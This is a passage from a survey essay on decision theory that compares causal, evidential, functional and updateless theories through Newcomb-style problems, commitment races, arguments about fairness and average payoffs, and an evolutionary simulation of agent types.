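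Schwarz also suggests another way to make agents resist blackmail, which is to give a CDT agent enough pride that she would rather ruin both herself and the blackmailer than submit. Refusing is then her best option even after the demand arrives, and blackmailers who know this will avoid her. Pride isn't a perfect substitute for FDT, since she would also refuse a blackmailer who picked victims at random, whom an FDT agent would pay. But she never has to act against her own preferences about the situation she is in. Schwarz admits that he can't prove from neutral premises that one ought to pay the dollar, but he thinks the other side can't prove the opposite either.

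Schwarz's Procreation case is harder for FDT's defenders to answer. In it, a man has children, which makes his life miserable, because his father may have faced the same choice and followed FDT. In Bomb and the blackmail case, defenders can point to the people whom the policy saves from a bomb or a blackmailer. But everyone who faces the choice in Procreation already exists, and among these people, those who follow FDT have worse lives. Schwarz says he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which they do better.

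One reader argued that the story is incoherent, since there would be no first ancestor if every ancestor followed FDT and existed only because the one before him had children. Schwarz replied that he meant only that the father probably followed FDT, which avoids the regress.

Choosing policies doesn't obviously help. The son could favour a policy on which men in his father's position have children and men in his own don't, but by the same reasoning his father would have favoured a policy that exempted himself. A TDT agent declines to have children if he treats his own existence as fixed, but has them if he recomputes whether he exists. An FDT agent also has children, as does a UDT agent who thinks his father's output would match his own.

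### Which prior?

MacAskill also has a simpler objection to judging choices by the prior. Suppose I originally expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. The prior favours avocado, yet obviously I should eat the hummus. Demski answers that the prior favours the policy of eating whichever I turn out to like. This reply succeeds for the same reason that Dai's agent could learn from the balls drawn from an urn.

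An updateless agent can even learn that she was wrong about a coin. In counterfactual mugging, paying is worthwhile if the prior probability of tails is above 1/101, or about 1%. Suppose the agent initially thinks the coin is fair but learns, before seeing it land heads, that it lands tails only once in a thousand tosses. A policy of paying after this discovery would gain her 0.001 × $10,000 = $10 on average and cost her 0.999 × $100 = $99.90, so she refuses. She can make the right choice using her prior because it already included the possibility of such a coin.

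The prior causes trouble in two other situations. The first is when agents began with different priors. If one originally gave tails a probability of 50% and another gave it 0.1%, both become certain of heads when they see the coin, and two agents who updated would then agree that they should keep their money. If the agents are updateless, one pays and the other refuses, and no later evidence about the coin can bring them to agree. The second is when an agent has to supply the probabilities herself. In Newcomb's problem and its relatives the probabilities are given, which hides how much depends on them. Outside such problems, nobody has shown which probabilities an agent ought to start with.

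The other situation is when the prior left out something that turns out to be true. An agent can't have planned for a possibility that never occurred to her, so her old policy may be bad, or may even require an action that she has just learned is impossible. FDT shares this problem with UDT because its formula takes a probability distribution as given and doesn't specify when the agent should have formed it. In Bomb, for example, learning of the predictor's existence was an observation, and an agent who used a prior from before that point would have to consider every bomb that might be in a box for any reason. A TDT agent is less exposed to the problem because she updates on everything except, on one reading, the consequences of her own output.

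### Facts of logic

A similar question arises about facts that an agent learns by calculation. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging looks up the trillionth digit of pi instead of tossing a coin. If the digit is odd, she asks the agent for $100. If it is even, she gives the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid had it been odd. An agent who hasn't calculated the digit would want to be someone who pays. If the agent then calculates it and finds that it is odd, should the agent still pay?

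An agent who is updateless about logic as well as observation also disregards mathematical facts she has learned. But she has to calculate something to compare policies, so she can't disregard all of them, and she has no principled way to tell which to treat as open. An agent who must decide how early to choose a policy faces the same difficulty.

One participant in the discussion of Soto's post proposed that an agent should update on her computations but not on her observations. She would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and would still take only one transparent box and pay the driver who rescued her. She would lose money when a predictor used a digit of pi in place of a coin flip, but the participant thought such cases rare and the loss acceptable. Another participant's reason for treating the two differently was that a coin that landed heads could have landed tails,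 while an odd digit of pi could never have been even.

Soto replied that, like the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, he doubted there is a sharp line between knowledge gained by reasoning and knowledge gained by observation. Drescher had expressed the same doubt in his exchange with Yudkowsky. Soto was more worried that other agents might not show the same restraint. An agent who changes her behaviour when she works out what her rivals will do may give them a way to exploit her.

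### Commitment races

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each must dare or swerve. A driver's payoff might be 1 for daring while the other swerves, -1 for swerving while the other dares, 0 if both swerve, and -10 if they crash. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins if the other driver still has his and notices in time.

*The Commitment Races problem*, a post quoted in *Open-minded updatelessness*, describes what happens when both drivers understand this. Each wants to commit first, which leaves her little time to think. Suppose that if she waits, the other driver will commit and she will have to swerve. She thinks that if she commits now, he will give way with probability *y*. Committing is worth *y* − 10 × (1 − *y*) and waiting is worth −1, so she commits if *y* is above 9/11, or about 82%. If both drivers assign a probability that high, they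 both commit and crash.

A driver can lose the advantage by predicting what the other driver will do, as well as by seeing it. If she works out that he will dare, and would swerve because of it, he has a reason to dare. Soto argues that even vague thoughts about an opponent's incentives can have this effect. Agents are therefore under pressure to settle on a policy while knowing as little as possible.

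CDT agents can join a commitment race if they have a way to bind themselves. UDT agents and FDT agents who choose policies don't need one, because they already act as though they had committed themselves according to the prior. This helps them against an opponent who can predict them and will give way, but it is dangerous when two such agents meet. A TDT agent who treats the other's commitment as a settled fact will swerve, which avoids the crash but lets anyone who knows this exploit her.

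Yudkowsky objected to Soto that an updateless agent never needs to fear information, because she can learn anything and then respond as her past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the problem is that the agent has to decide, before learning something, whether her actions will depend on it. Letting them depend on it helps her respond well, but it can also let others exploit her. Which matters more depends on her prior, so agents with different priors can adopt conflicting policies.

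Soto also doubted that greater intelligence would remove the difficulty. A better Go player finds it easier to beat a human, but not to beat a copy of herself. Smarter agents may get better at cooperating, but also at getting a little more than their share. Soto had no proof that clashes would be common, and he offered the argument as a reason not to assume that advanced agents will automatically coordinate.

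### Revising the prior

*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes a compromise for agents who discover possibilities they had never considered. Such an agent works out what prior she should have had at the start, given the possibilities she can now conceive of, then follows the policy that this prior favours, as far as her past actions allow.

The post uses a version of Chicken in which Alice sees what the other driver does before she chooses. A normal driver predicts her perfectly, and dares only if she would swerve in response. A crazy driver dares whatever she would do. With the payoffs above, Alice gets:

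| If the other driver dares, Alice would | Against a normal driver | Against a crazy driver |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | 1 | −10 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 |

If *p* is the probability that the driver is crazy, being willing to dare is worth 1 − 11*p* and being willing to swerve is worth −1, so swerving is the better policy when *p* is above 2/11, or about 18%.

Suppose it has never occurred to Alice that a driver might be crazy. She plans to dare, then sees the other driver dare, and only then thinks of it. A "closed-minded" agent would keep to her plan and crash. Alice is open-minded, and decides that she should have given crazy drivers a probability of 50%. Daring had an expected utility of −4.5 under that prior, so she swerves.

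But a normal driver can foresee this and dare in order to make her think of crazy drivers. She then swerves and gets −1, when she would have got 1 by being closed-minded. The post shows that an agent whose awareness can grow can't always both follow the best policy by her revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. It favours following the best policy, since the alternative is to keep daring even when she thinks it quite likely that the other driver is crazy.

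This choice seems reasonable, but it gives up some of what made updateless theories attractive. An open-minded agent may want to become closed-minded if other people would treat her differently as a result, so she may not endorse her own way of deciding. The post also leaves open how she should choose her revised prior, so the disagreement about priors returns whenever she thinks of something new.

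### Dai's later doubts

By 2023 Dai, who had largely stopped working on decision theory, was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. It had first looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once, but he now thought its main lesson might be that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised. He listed seven problems, most of which he considered wide open. They included commitment races, the lack of an account of logical conditionals, and the conflict with indexically selfish values. He also asked how people could apply a theory that assumes an agent can read her own source code. If reasoning about which copy one might be is a matter of preference, he asked, where do those preferences come from?

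One of his problems doesn't involve observations and affects TDT and FDT as much as UDT. Suppose most members of a population follow UDT and the rest follow CDT. They meet in random pairs to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and nobody can tell which theory a partner follows. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. Let *u* be the proportion who follow UDT. UDT agents each expect 2*u* if they all cooperate and 1 if they all defect, so they cooperate whenever *u* is above one half. The CDT agents defect, getting 3 with UDT partners and 1 with CDT partners, for an average of 1 + 2*u*.

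A CDT agent in this population therefore averages exactly 1 more than a UDT agent. If 90% follow UDT, CDT agents average 2.8 and UDT agents average 1.8. Defenders reply that you always benefit when others wrongly believe that your choice is tied to theirs, just as you benefit from being able to cheat when nobody suspects it. Dai pointed out that the advantage isn't symmetrical, because when most agents follow CDT, everyone defects and the few UDT agents gain nothing from being rare. So a CDT agent among cooperative UDT agents would have no reason, by her own standards, to become one of them.

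## Whether a higher average payoff shows a theory to be right

Dai's population, where a few followers of CDT earn more than the UDT agents around them, is awkward because the main argument for the newer theories is that their followers do better. Yudkowsky and Soares call this their primary case for FDT. Their argument from utility can be set out as follows:

1. A theory of instrumental rationality is about how to get what one wants, so the right test of it is how much utility its followers get, on average, in fair problems.
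2. In every fair problem, followers of FDT get at least as much as followers of any rival theory, and in some problems they get more.
3. So FDT is the best theory of instrumental rationality.

They conclude only that FDT may be the correct theory. They say they don't know whether it is optimal, or even how to define optimality.

The argument is limited to fair problems because no theory does best everywhere. A mind reader might pay $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT. A predictor might reward exactly those who always pick the alphabetically first option, but nobody would conclude that alphabetical order is a good guide to action.

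Causal decision theorists say that Newcomb's problem also rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabetical predictor pays people for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons. They add that the complaint proves little by itself, since anyone could make it about a problem in which their favourite theory does badly. It is convincing in the alphabetical case because choosing by alphabetical order does badly in nearly every other problem.

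### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The argument from utility extends an older argument for one-boxing, which takes its name from the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers face a predictor who is right 99% of the time:

| | Box B was full | Box B was empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get nothing | $990,000 |
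| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers are far richer on average. But among people who found the box full, two-boxers are $1,000 richer, and the same is true among people who found it empty.

Two-boxers think only the comparison within each column is relevant, because it compares people who had the same options. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. Someone who can have $10 or $20 and takes the $10 ends up richer than someone who can have $1 or $2 and takes the $2, but only the second person chose well. Joyce said much the same about Rachel, who never had the chance to get $1 million.

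On Barnett's account of Joyce's reply, the agent believes when she chooses that she can't affect the prediction, so her options are some fixed amount *N* and *N* + $1,000. The averages of $990,000 and $11,000 describe groups of people, and she is not choosing between them. Barnett accepts this reply but still favours one-boxing, because the agent also knows that the prediction reliably tracks whatever she chooses. So one can favour one-boxing without relying on the argument about wealth.

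In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) challenges the claim that the two-boxers who got $1,000 never had an opportunity to get more. He compares Newcomb's problem with Frankfurt cases, which come from the debate about free will. In a typical case, a man makes a choice for himself, but a device in his brain would have forced the same choice if he had been about to choose differently. People who use these examples usually claim that he had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this can't defend two-boxing with the claim about opportunities. A two-boxer can still use that defense if she denies that the device deprives the man of opportunities.

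FDT's defenders also need a reason to treat average payoffs differently in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem. In the smoking lesion problem, people who abstain are richer on average than people who smoke, because fewer of them have the lesion. FDT's defenders dismiss that average and compare smokers and abstainers who all have the lesion. Two-boxers reason the same way about Newcomb's problem when they compare people who face the same box contents.

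Suppose someone assigns decision theories to people at random before anything else happens. In the smoking lesion problem, smokers and abstainers then have the lesion equally often, so the smokers come out $1,000 ahead. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor studies people after they have received their theories, so the one-boxers mostly find a million dollars. FDT does best in both problems by this measure. But a two-boxer would run a different experiment, in which the experimenter waits until the predictor has left and then tells people at random what to take. Two-boxers come out $1,000 ahead in that experiment. The averages therefore depend on when the experimenter intervenes, and followers of FDT and CDT disagree about when that should be.

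Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, concludes that the "why ain'cha rich?" argument leads to deadlock, and that a more recent version by Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden doesn't break it. Comparing only people with equal opportunities hasn't ended the dispute either. Wells describes a problem in which, he argues, followers of EDT end up poorer than followers of CDT even though both had the same opportunities. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* replies that his example could describe any of four problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well in all of them.

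In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells defend two-boxing but give counterexamples to the dominance principle on which the usual argument for it relies. They instead base their argument on a principle that links rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value. Taking both boxes maximises actual value because it yields $1,000 more than taking only box B, whatever box B contains. Refuting the dominance principle would therefore not be enough to establish one-boxing.

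### Which acts are rational and which dispositions pay

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, says that whether FDT agents do better depends on how one measures success. One measure is how much each agent gets over a lifetime, including the effect of her disposition on which problems she faces. An engineer can use this measure to decide what kind of agent to build. Another is how well each agent does from then on when both are placed in the same situation.

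By the second measure, CDT often does better. If both agents see a million dollars in a transparent box, the CDT agent leaves with $1,001,000 and the FDT agent with $1,000,000. If both receive the mechanical blackmailer's letter, the CDT agent loses $1,000 and the FDT agent loses $1,000,000. Schwarz thinks comparing agents this way, across a wide range of problems however they arose, is a better test than average success in a population, though he admits he can't prove it.

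A reader of Schwarz's post objected that the situations where CDT does better are much rarer than those where FDT does, provided the predictors are reliable. Counting every situation equally is like judging a vaccine only by how ill people get after catching the disease. Schwarz could answer that someone who already has the disease needs to know about treatment rather than vaccination.

The two theories may therefore be answers to different questions. FDT would identify the disposition with the highest average payoff, and CDT would identify the best act for someone in a given situation, whatever her disposition. This would explain why defenders of each theory can cite figures in its favour. But it would undermine the first premise of the argument from utility, because average payoffs would then measure how good a disposition is rather than whether an act is rational.

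Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept this division. They say that an FDT agent can adopt the best disposition on the spot by choosing as it requires. Their argument also depends on the premise that an act is rational if it comes from the disposition with the highest average payoff in fair problems. Joyce and Schwarz deny that premise, and the payoffs can't show that it is true.

FDT isn't guaranteed to be the engineer's best choice either. Schwarz notes that an engineer shouldn't build an FDT agent for a world where someone punishes FDT agents. He would prefer to build a CDT agent who cares about other people. Suppose two twins each serve five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent, and that if only one confesses, she goes free while the other serves ten. If each twin cares equally about both sentences, she wants to minimise the total:

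| | Other twin stays silent | Other twin confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2 years in total | 10 years in total |
| Confess | 10 years in total | 10 years in total |

For a CDT agent with these preferences, staying silent is never worse and sometimes better, so she can do it without treating her twin's choice as linked to her own. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems almost never arise in a world like ours.

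Yudkowsky and Soares think such cases are common, especially for computer programs, which are easier to copy and predict than people. They give an everyday example. Getting fit is worth $1,000,000 to someone but takes a few dozen trips to the gym, and skipping a trip is worth $1,000 to her. A CDT agent always skips, because she doesn't think that going today will make her later selves go. An FDT agent goes, because she faces much the same decision each week and expects to keep making it in the same way. The example exaggerates CDT's difficulty, since going today may well *cause* her to go next week by starting a habit.

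Barnett points out that someone choosing what to program into a machine can ignore problems the machine will never face, but a theory of ideal rationality has to cover them. So the rarity of Newcomb's problem supports Schwarz's argument about what to program, but it doesn't settle which choice is rational.

### What makes a problem fair

The second premise is that FDT does best in fair problems, so it depends on what "fair" means. Yudkowsky and Soares informally define a fair problem as one in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. Yudkowsky's *Fair problem class* (2017) gives a similar definition, under which payoffs may depend on an agent's choices and policies but not directly on her algorithm. For example, a rule that pays $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y is fair, but it would be unfair if it paid the $10 only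 to agents who chose X because it comes first alphabetically.

Even if payoffs depend only on behaviour, one still has to specify which behaviour counts. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* assigns different classes of fair problem to different theories. For a version of TDT that updates, payoffs may depend only on how the agent behaves given the observations she actually receives. For updateless theories, they may also depend on how she would behave given any other observation. Adding a narrower class that suits CDT gives three classes, each of which contains the one above it:

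| What the payoff may depend on, apart from chance | Example | Theories suited to the class |
|---|---|---|
| The effects of the agent's act | Smoking lesion | CDT, TDT, FDT, UDT |
| Also predictions or copies of her response to what she observes | Newcomb's problem with an opaque box | TDT, FDT, UDT |
| Also her responses to observations she never makes | Counterfactual mugging | FDT, UDT |

(The versions of FDT and UDT that choose policies are the safest in the widest class, because the others may fail to coordinate their responses.)

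FDT agents do as well as CDT agents in the narrowest class of problems and can do better in the wider classes that contain it. FDT's record therefore doesn't just reflect the choice of a convenient class. An FDT agent also doesn't need to know in advance which class her problem belongs to.

However, the result depends on measuring payoffs before the agent observes anything. An updateless agent gains $4,950 on average from being disposed to pay in counterfactual mugging, but once the coin has landed heads, she is $100 poorer than someone who refuses. The wider classes also look fair only to someone who already accepts FDT's account of dependence. Schwarz notes that causal decision theorists can call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payout depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent can't control, as well as on her choice. If "depends" instead means that her act is evidence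 about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. He concludes that FDT does not do best under any neutral definition of fairness.

Some problems are hard to classify as fair or unfair. In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, for example, an agent seems to lose money because she can compute the prediction. One participant in the online discussion *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* thought that the problem didn't seem fair in spirit and didn't fit any of the classes he had considered. Another replied that some formal definitions of fairness do include it, and thought it looks quite fair if it is repeated many times and the predictor learns from the agent's earlier choices. Whether FDT's defenders have to explain the loss therefore depends on the definition of fairness, which nobody has settled.

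### Problems built against TDT and FDT

One can also design a problem that an FDT agent is bound to lose without anyone examining how she makes decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game whose organiser has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while followers of other theories may win. The organiser's rule doesn't mention the player's algorithm, only whether her act matches the copy's. (If there are two acts and she can toss a coin that is independent of her copy's, she escapes half the time.)

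In one variant of Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent gets more than an FDT agent. An experimenter simulates an FDT agent in front of the boxes, fills box B if the simulation takes one box, and then offers the same boxes to everyone. The simulation takes one box, so box B is full. An FDT agent takes only that box and gets $1,000,000, while a CDT agent takes both and gets $1,001,000. The FDT agent couldn't do better by taking both, because the simulation would have done the same and she would have received only $1,000. A TDT agent would have the same problem if the experimenter simulated a TDT agent instead.

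Every visitor finds the same boxes, and nobody checks which theory she follows. If that is enough to make the game fair, the second premise is false. Yudkowsky and Soares think the copying game is intuitively unfair to the FDT agent. They suggest comparing her result with a CDT agent's result in a game built around a copy of the CDT agent. Both agents then lose the copying game. In the variant of Newcomb's problem, a simulated CDT agent would take both boxes and so leave box B empty for everyone. The CDT agent would then get $1,000, compared with the $1,000,000 the FDT agent gets when the simulated agent follows FDT.

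This correction is reasonable, but Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general, principled way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another. They also lack the simple formal test of fairness they would like. So when they claim that FDT never loses in a fair problem, they are reporting that they haven't found an intuitively fair counterexample.

Agents can gain or lose from the theories that people around them follow even when nobody has set a trap, as in Dai's population. This is a difficulty for any attempt to exclude problems whose description names a particular theory. If 90% of Dai's population follow UDT, Yudkowsky and Soares's correction would compare a UDT agent there, who averages 1.8, with a CDT agent in a population where 90% follow CDT. That CDT agent gets only 1, so UDT does better. However, someone who joins an existing population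 can't choose what the others follow, so the corrected comparison doesn't tell her how she would do best there.

### An evolutionary simulation

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) hoped to settle the matter by experiment instead of philosophical argument. He simulated populations in which higher earnings made agents more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. In each generation, 1% of agents reproduced, 1% died, and 0.1% changed type at random.

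The first game was a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid each player 7 and mutual defection paid 4, while a lone defector got 10 and the other player got 1. The population had 10,000 agents, divided equally between FDT agents, "Defectors", who stood for followers of CDT, and "Cooperators", who always cooperated. Before each round, a signal told each player the other's type with 90% accuracy. Under these conditions, an FDT agent cooperates only if the signal says that her partner also follows FDT. Topper's figures give the following average payoffs in the first generation:

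| | Against Defectors | Against Cooperators | Against FDT agents | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Defector | 4 | 10 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1 | 7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

FDT agents did slightly worse than Defectors against the other two types, because they sometimes mistook a partner for one of their own. They gained more than they lost by this when they met each other, and they came to dominate the population. They also came to dominate when the signal was about 65% accurate. At 60% or below, they always defected and did no better than CDT agents.

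FDT agents also took over when CDT agents began as a large majority, but only with the help of mutation. Without it, the ratio stayed at about nine to one. Topper reports that the FDT agents began to cooperate only once the two groups were about equal in size. Until then they behaved exactly as CDT agents did, so mutation must have increased their numbers, not higher earnings. (His own formulas imply a much lower threshold. If the signal is 90% accurate and only these two types exist, cooperation pays once FDT agents make up about 6.5% of the population.)

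The second game was the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who was right 99% of the time. An FDT agent averages 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910, and a CDT agent averages 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100. FDT agents took over quickly, even when everyone began with CDT and FDT appeared only through mutation. Topper then chose the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random. FDT quickly dominated in three of six runs, where the accuracy was at least 68.9%. When one-boxing wouldn't earn more, FDT agents take both boxes and earn the same as CDT agents.

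In the third game, players tried to guess two thirds of the average of everyone's guesses between 0 and 100. A third of the players guessed at random, a third followed CDT and a third followed FDT. In the first round the CDT agents guessed 23.68 and the FDT agents guessed 21.05, which was exactly right. The population eventually settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

This last result is weak evidence about CDT because Topper made the CDT agents ignore the other CDT agents when they estimated the average. He concedes that this makes their behaviour "perhaps rather shallow". A CDT agent can predict what similar people will guess without thinking that her own guess influences theirs. If the CDT agents had predicted each other's guesses, both groups would have guessed 20 in the first round and been right.

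The other two games don't show that FDT is correct either, because Topper built the disputed dependencies into them. He programmed the predictor to respond to what each agent would do, and a causal decision theorist already agrees that one-boxers get rich in such a world. The simulation does show that modest accuracy can be enough for FDT to spread.

The prisoner's dilemma also seems unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's own standard. The signal shows which theory a player follows, not what she will do. A CDT agent who decided to cooperate would still send a Defector's signal, so FDT agents would usually defect against her.

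Topper didn't include Schwarz's alternative, a CDT agent who cares about others. If she cared equally about every partner, she would always cooperate, like the Cooperators, who earned the least. But if she cared only about partners whose signal matched her own type, then in the first generation's conditions she would cooperate with her own kind and defect against everyone else. She would earn as much as an FDT agent, so natural selection wouldn't favour either over the other.
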